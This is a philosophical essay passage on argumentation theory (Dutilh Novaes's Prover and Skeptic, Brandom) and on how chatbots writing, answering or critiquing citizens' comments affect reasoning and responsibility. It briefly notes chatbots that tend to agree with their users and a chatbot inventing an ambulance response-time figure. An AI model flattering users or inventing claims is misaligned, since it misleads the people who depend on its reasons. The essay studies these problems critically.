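The researchers also asked how likely the students were to share the dialogue with someone who wanted similar advice. They found no significant difference between the accurate version and the two bad ones (p = .192), though a larger study might find one. If there is no difference, readers who can tell good advice from bad would still pass on both, adding to what needs other people's attention.

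## What is lost when people leave giving reasons to a machine?

Whoever sent the town those 9,000 comments mostly avoided typing, but a resident who asks a chatbot for a single comment may also skip checking whether the reasons hold up. In her 2020 book *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, Dutilh Novaes examines the strictest form of this checking, mathematical proof, and argues that it takes two people, or one person who has learned to play both parts.

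### Prover and Skeptic

Dutilh Novaes calls the two parties Prover and Skeptic. Prover proposes the steps of a proof, and Skeptic grants or refuses premises, asks why a step follows, and looks for counterexamples. *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues* (2020), the chapter that sets out the model, draws largely on Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who described how mathematicians improve proofs by trying to refute them.

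Suppose Prover wants to show that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number, so she adds two of them: (2k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1). This is a multiple of 2, so it is even. Skeptic tries 3 and 5, which add up to 8, but no whole number k makes 4k + 2 equal to 8. Prover used the same k for both numbers, so she has only shown that an odd number added to itself gives an even one. She starts again with 2k + 1 and 2m + 1, which add up to 2(k + m + 1), and Skeptic has no further objection.

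Skeptic never doubted the conclusion, and 8 is even. He objected because the first proof didn't establish it. In *Deduction as a dialogical device*, a review of the book, Stovall identifies three features of deduction that Dutilh Novaes wants to explain. One is that people set aside their own beliefs, as Skeptic did. Another is necessity, as in the repaired proof, where no choice of k and m gives an odd sum. The third is that each step is easy to follow. Dutilh Novaes argues that necessity and clear steps help to convince a stubborn opponent, while setting beliefs aside helps people take up each other's perspectives.

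Prover and Skeptic are opponents, but they also cooperate. Brandom, in *The Pragmatist Roots and Some Expressivist Extensions*, a commentary on the book, finds it striking that by attacking and defending the argument, the two jointly examine whether it deserves acceptance. A Skeptic who rejected everything, or who accepted Prover's first attempt without question, would be no use to her.

Most published proofs contain no such dialogue. According to Dutilh Novaes, this is because the author has internalised Skeptic and dealt with the objections before anyone else could raise them. French discusses this as the "built-in opponent" conception of deduction in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*. In the example, the letter m is all that remains of the objection, and a reader who sees only the final version may never wonder why the letter is there.

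Stovall also reports Dutilh Novaes's view that deduction is a cultural adaptation, not a genetic one. If she is right, people have to learn to be their own Skeptic, presumably by meeting real ones first. Someone who always gets finished arguments from a machine might then never learn. This last claim is an inference from her account and needs its own evidence.

### What a claim commits you to

Letters about a road rarely contain proofs, so applying the Prover and Skeptic model to public debate takes a further step. Brandom supplies that step by treating the two as special versions of roles that all reasoning needs. In the game of giving and asking for reasons, every claim is a commitment, and Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as using one's authority "to make oneself responsible". To understand a claim, others have to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it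 and what it rules out.

Brandom borrows an example from the philosopher Huw Price to show why it matters that claims rule out other claims. One person says that Fred is in the kitchen and sets off to find him. Another says that Fred is in the garden. The first agrees, but still says that Fred is in the kitchen and keeps walking. What he learns can't guide him, because he doesn't treat any claim as ruling out another.

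Brandom calls a practice "dogmatic" if people in it only give reasons for claims, so that they end up entitled to everything, and "skeptical" if they only give reasons against claims, so that they have no way of earning entitlement to anything. A chatbot that gives each side reasons for what it already thinks makes public debate more dogmatic in this sense, unless people also use the chatbot to test those reasons.

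### Who gets to play?

Brandom's description leaves open who may take part. Dutilh Novaes's article "Who Gets to Play?", which she cites in the UQAM abstract, appeared in December 2025 in an issue of the *European Journal of Pragmatism and American Philosophy* that included a symposium on Brandom and political theory.

Other contributors to the issue disagree with Brandom about admission, though she may not share their views. Dieleman (2025, *Norms and novelty in the space of reasons*) argues that his theory gives us no tools to understand how women were historically excluded or how they have gained access. Huetter-Almerigi (2025, *Who or What Governs the “Game of Giving and Asking for Reasons”?*) contrasts him with Richard Rorty, who starts by presuming that someone is a person and then tries to interpret what she says as serving rational ends. Huetter-Almerigi thinks a theory has to start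 there to respect people's sense that their own point of view matters.

If people earn a place in the discussion by reasoning fluently, a chatbot that can argue has a fair claim to one too, and someone who expresses herself badly has to prove herself. If people have a place because they are persons, she has hers before she speaks, and others owe her some effort to work out what she means.

### When a chatbot writes the reasons

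Suppose a care worker at the nursing home in the earlier example asks a chatbot to write her comment on the town's plan to close the road. If she tells it that ambulances use the road, she has supplied the reason herself and the chatbot has only phrased it. If she just types "write an objection to the road closure", she gets reasons that she has never tested, and she has done neither Prover's work nor Skeptic's.

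She is responsible for the comment in both cases, much as a minister is responsible for a speech that somebody else wrote. Suppose the chatbot added that the closure will double ambulance response times. By signing, she committed herself to that claim, but she has no answer when the official asks where the figure comes from. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that generative systems have no internal place where claims can be "tested, withdrawn, or defended". That seems overstated as a description of what chatbots do, since they often defend or withdraw a figure when a user challenges it. But the chatbot loses nothing by backing down, whereas the care worker may lose the official's trust.

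The clearest gain is that some people get a fairer hearing. A care worker who left school early, or who is writing in her third language, may know more about the ambulances than anyone else in town and still seem not worth reading. Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads people to give a speaker too little credit. Bondy (2009), in *When Reasons Don’t Work*, extends the idea to people who offer arguments and calls it "argumentative injustice". A chatbot can remove the spelling mistakes and awkward phrasing that trigger the prejudice. Dutilh Novaes's theory gives weight to power, so this should count as a benefit under it.

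But using a chatbot can also make a complaint less specific. Casuso, in *Countering the Pathologies of Recognition*, describes people who must fit their experience into established categories to get a complaint heard, and who often lose what was specific about it. The care worker might have written, "They come at night with the siren off so they don't wake the residents." A chatbot might turn this into "Closure may adversely affect emergency access." The official learns less from the second sentence and has probably read it many times before.

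Casuso also distinguishes complaints that someone has misapplied a standard from complaints that the standard is inadequate. The chatbot helps the care worker meet the town's idea of a good comment, but it doesn't change that idea. If everyone else's comments become more polished, a resident who writes without help may look worse than before.

### When a chatbot answers them

Now suppose the town is short of staff and has a chatbot reply to objections. The care worker might get a fuller answer than any official has time to write, and she can ask ten follow-up questions. Her reasoning might improve. But the officials lose practice at defending the plan and may never find out where it is weak.

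She also wanted her objection to reach somebody who could change the plan. If the chatbot concedes that ambulances need the road but no official ever hears of it, she hasn't persuaded anyone who could do so. If it assures her that ambulance crews will be able to lower the bollards, it is unclear whether the town has promised anything. On Brandom's account, someone has to take responsibility for a claim, so the town would have to stand by what its chatbot tells people.

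The philosopher Martina Orlandi sees a loss even when the chatbot is right and the user changes her mind. ISPR's *I'd Rather Talk to an AI* (2025) gives the abstract of her talk on the experiments in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Some of those theories target minorities or scientists, and Orlandi argues that giving them up can restore trust in those groups, but only if people rather than a machine deliver the correction. Derek Black's story fits her argument well, since the students who answered his statistics had first invited him to dinner.

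Orlandi's conclusion that a chatbot "necessarily" removes this benefit is too strong. Someone who stops believing that doctors are plotting against her might trust her own doctor more, even if a chatbot talked her out of it. Most people in Black's position aren't invited to such dinners, so the alternative to a chatbot is often no conversation.

### When a chatbot raises objections

The care worker could also write the comment herself and ask the chatbot to find fault with it. Suppose her draft demands that the road stay open to all traffic but also complains that the traffic keeps the residents awake. The chatbot points out that the two are in tension, and she has to decide what to change. Brandom takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman the point that when your commitments conflict, you have to give something up, but logic doesn't determine what. She might drop the complaint about noise,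 or ask for a closure that lets ambulances through. Either way the claim is hers, and she can defend it because she has already dealt with the objection.

Of the three uses, this one does the most to preserve skill and responsibility. It may also help people get a hearing, because most residents without a lawyer or lecturer in the family haven't had anyone to read their drafts critically.

However, it depends on the chatbot being a decent Skeptic. Models that tend to agree with their users would have accepted the first version of the proof. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) point to another weakness, that LLMs echo ideas that are popular in their training data. A chatbot might therefore object most to whatever is unusual in a draft, such as the silent ambulances. If she asks for objections every time, she may learn to anticipate them or just learn to wait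 for them, and Dutilh Novaes's account gives no way of telling which.

### Does outsourcing weaken understanding?

The broadest argument against leaving reasons to machines concerns what happens when everybody does it. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reflective justification, where you have access to good reasons for a belief and understand them, from reliabilist justification, where the belief comes from a source that usually gets things right. Hila argues that LLMs can offer only reliabilist justification. When their answers are reliable, people have less incentive to understand things for themselves, so they end up with correct beliefs they can't give reasons for. Because people depend on one another for what they know, a society in which many do this produces less reflective knowledge for anyone to draw on.

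Better models make this argument stronger, because the more often a model's answer is right, the less point there seems to be for people to work it out themselves.

Hila's argument allows for the obvious objection that most people have always held beliefs they can't justify, such as that the bridge they drive over will hold. People who don't understand the basis of a claim may rely on a source if they consistently check its reliability, and their duty to understand applies within their own area of competence. So the care worker may rely on a chatbot about traffic engineering, but the town's traffic engineer shouldn't. The loss therefore depends on how far outsourcing spreads among the people everyone else relies on to understand. Hila gives a conceptual argument and doesn't measure this spread.

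What is lost also depends on what people ask for. The care worker can ask for a conclusion, or she can ask why it holds and keep asking until she could explain it to a colleague. Dutilh Novaes suggests that arguments help people understand what they already accept on trust. If so, someone who questions a chatbot this way may end up with more reflective justification than she started with.

Hila proposes guidelines for individual users, norms within institutions, and organisational or legal constraints on how LLMs converse.

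### Chatbots that argue with their users

Musi and colleagues would rather change the chatbots. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT a child's question: how could I convince my parents that I need a new smartphone? It replied with a five-part strategy and offered to write the speech. It didn't ask how old the child was or why the child wanted the phone.

They propose a group of chatbot characters, or "parrots", that question the user instead. One challenges the user's starting points, another rebuts arguments, a third offers alternatives and a fourth points out fallacies. They tried the idea on three models. When the child said that all their friends had new phones, the version running on Claude 3.7 identified an appeal to popularity. The version on Llama 3.1 used only two of the four characters.

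The sample dialogues also have a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. The child's actual reason is about fitting in with friends, which isn't silly, but all three versions steer the child towards practical reasons, such as what the old phone can't do. The child may well end up with a better case to put to the parents, but one built on reasons that aren't the child's own. Characters who mostly ask and object could also drift towards Brandom's "skeptical" practice, in which nobody earns the right to a conclusion.

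Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, suggest a more formal design. An LLM drafts arguments and marks which ones support or attack others. A separate program, the solver, then determines which arguments stand. In a simple version, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if every argument that attacks it has been defeated.

Their example is a system that recommends medicine X because the patient's symptoms match a condition that X treats well. The physician adds that something in the patient's history rules X out. Nothing attacks her argument, so it defeats the argument for X, and the recommendation can change. If she then learned that the patient's genetic profile removed the danger, she could add that too. It would defeat her earlier objection, and the argument for X would stand again.

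This design partly answers the complaint that an LLM has nowhere to test or withdraw a claim, because the solver tests and withdraws claims outside the LLM and the physician can see the result. But the solver only works out what follows from the arguments it has, so it can't account for a problem in the patient's history that nobody has entered. The design therefore works best for people who already know enough to object. Vasileiou and colleagues present it as a vision and list open problems, including whether correcting the machine's arguments takes longer than doing the work alone.

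Both proposals assume that people want an argument. The child wanted a phone, and has little reason to sit through questioning first if an ordinary chatbot will write the speech without it. Schools and hospitals could require such systems, but someone writing to the council from home will probably use whatever is quickest.

The studies that Musi and colleagues cite don't settle whether these designs, or ordinary chatbots, change how well people reason. Herbold and colleagues found in 2023 that raters preferred ChatGPT's essays to ones by human writers, but this result concerns the quality of the essays, not the reasoning of people who use ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues (2025) come closer, finding that people made more accurate decisions on tasks such as graduate admissions when the AI assistant followed principles of deliberation. That accuracy is worth having, but it doesn't show whether using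 the assistant changes how well people reason without it. Musi and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to how talking to LLMs affects the way people argue.
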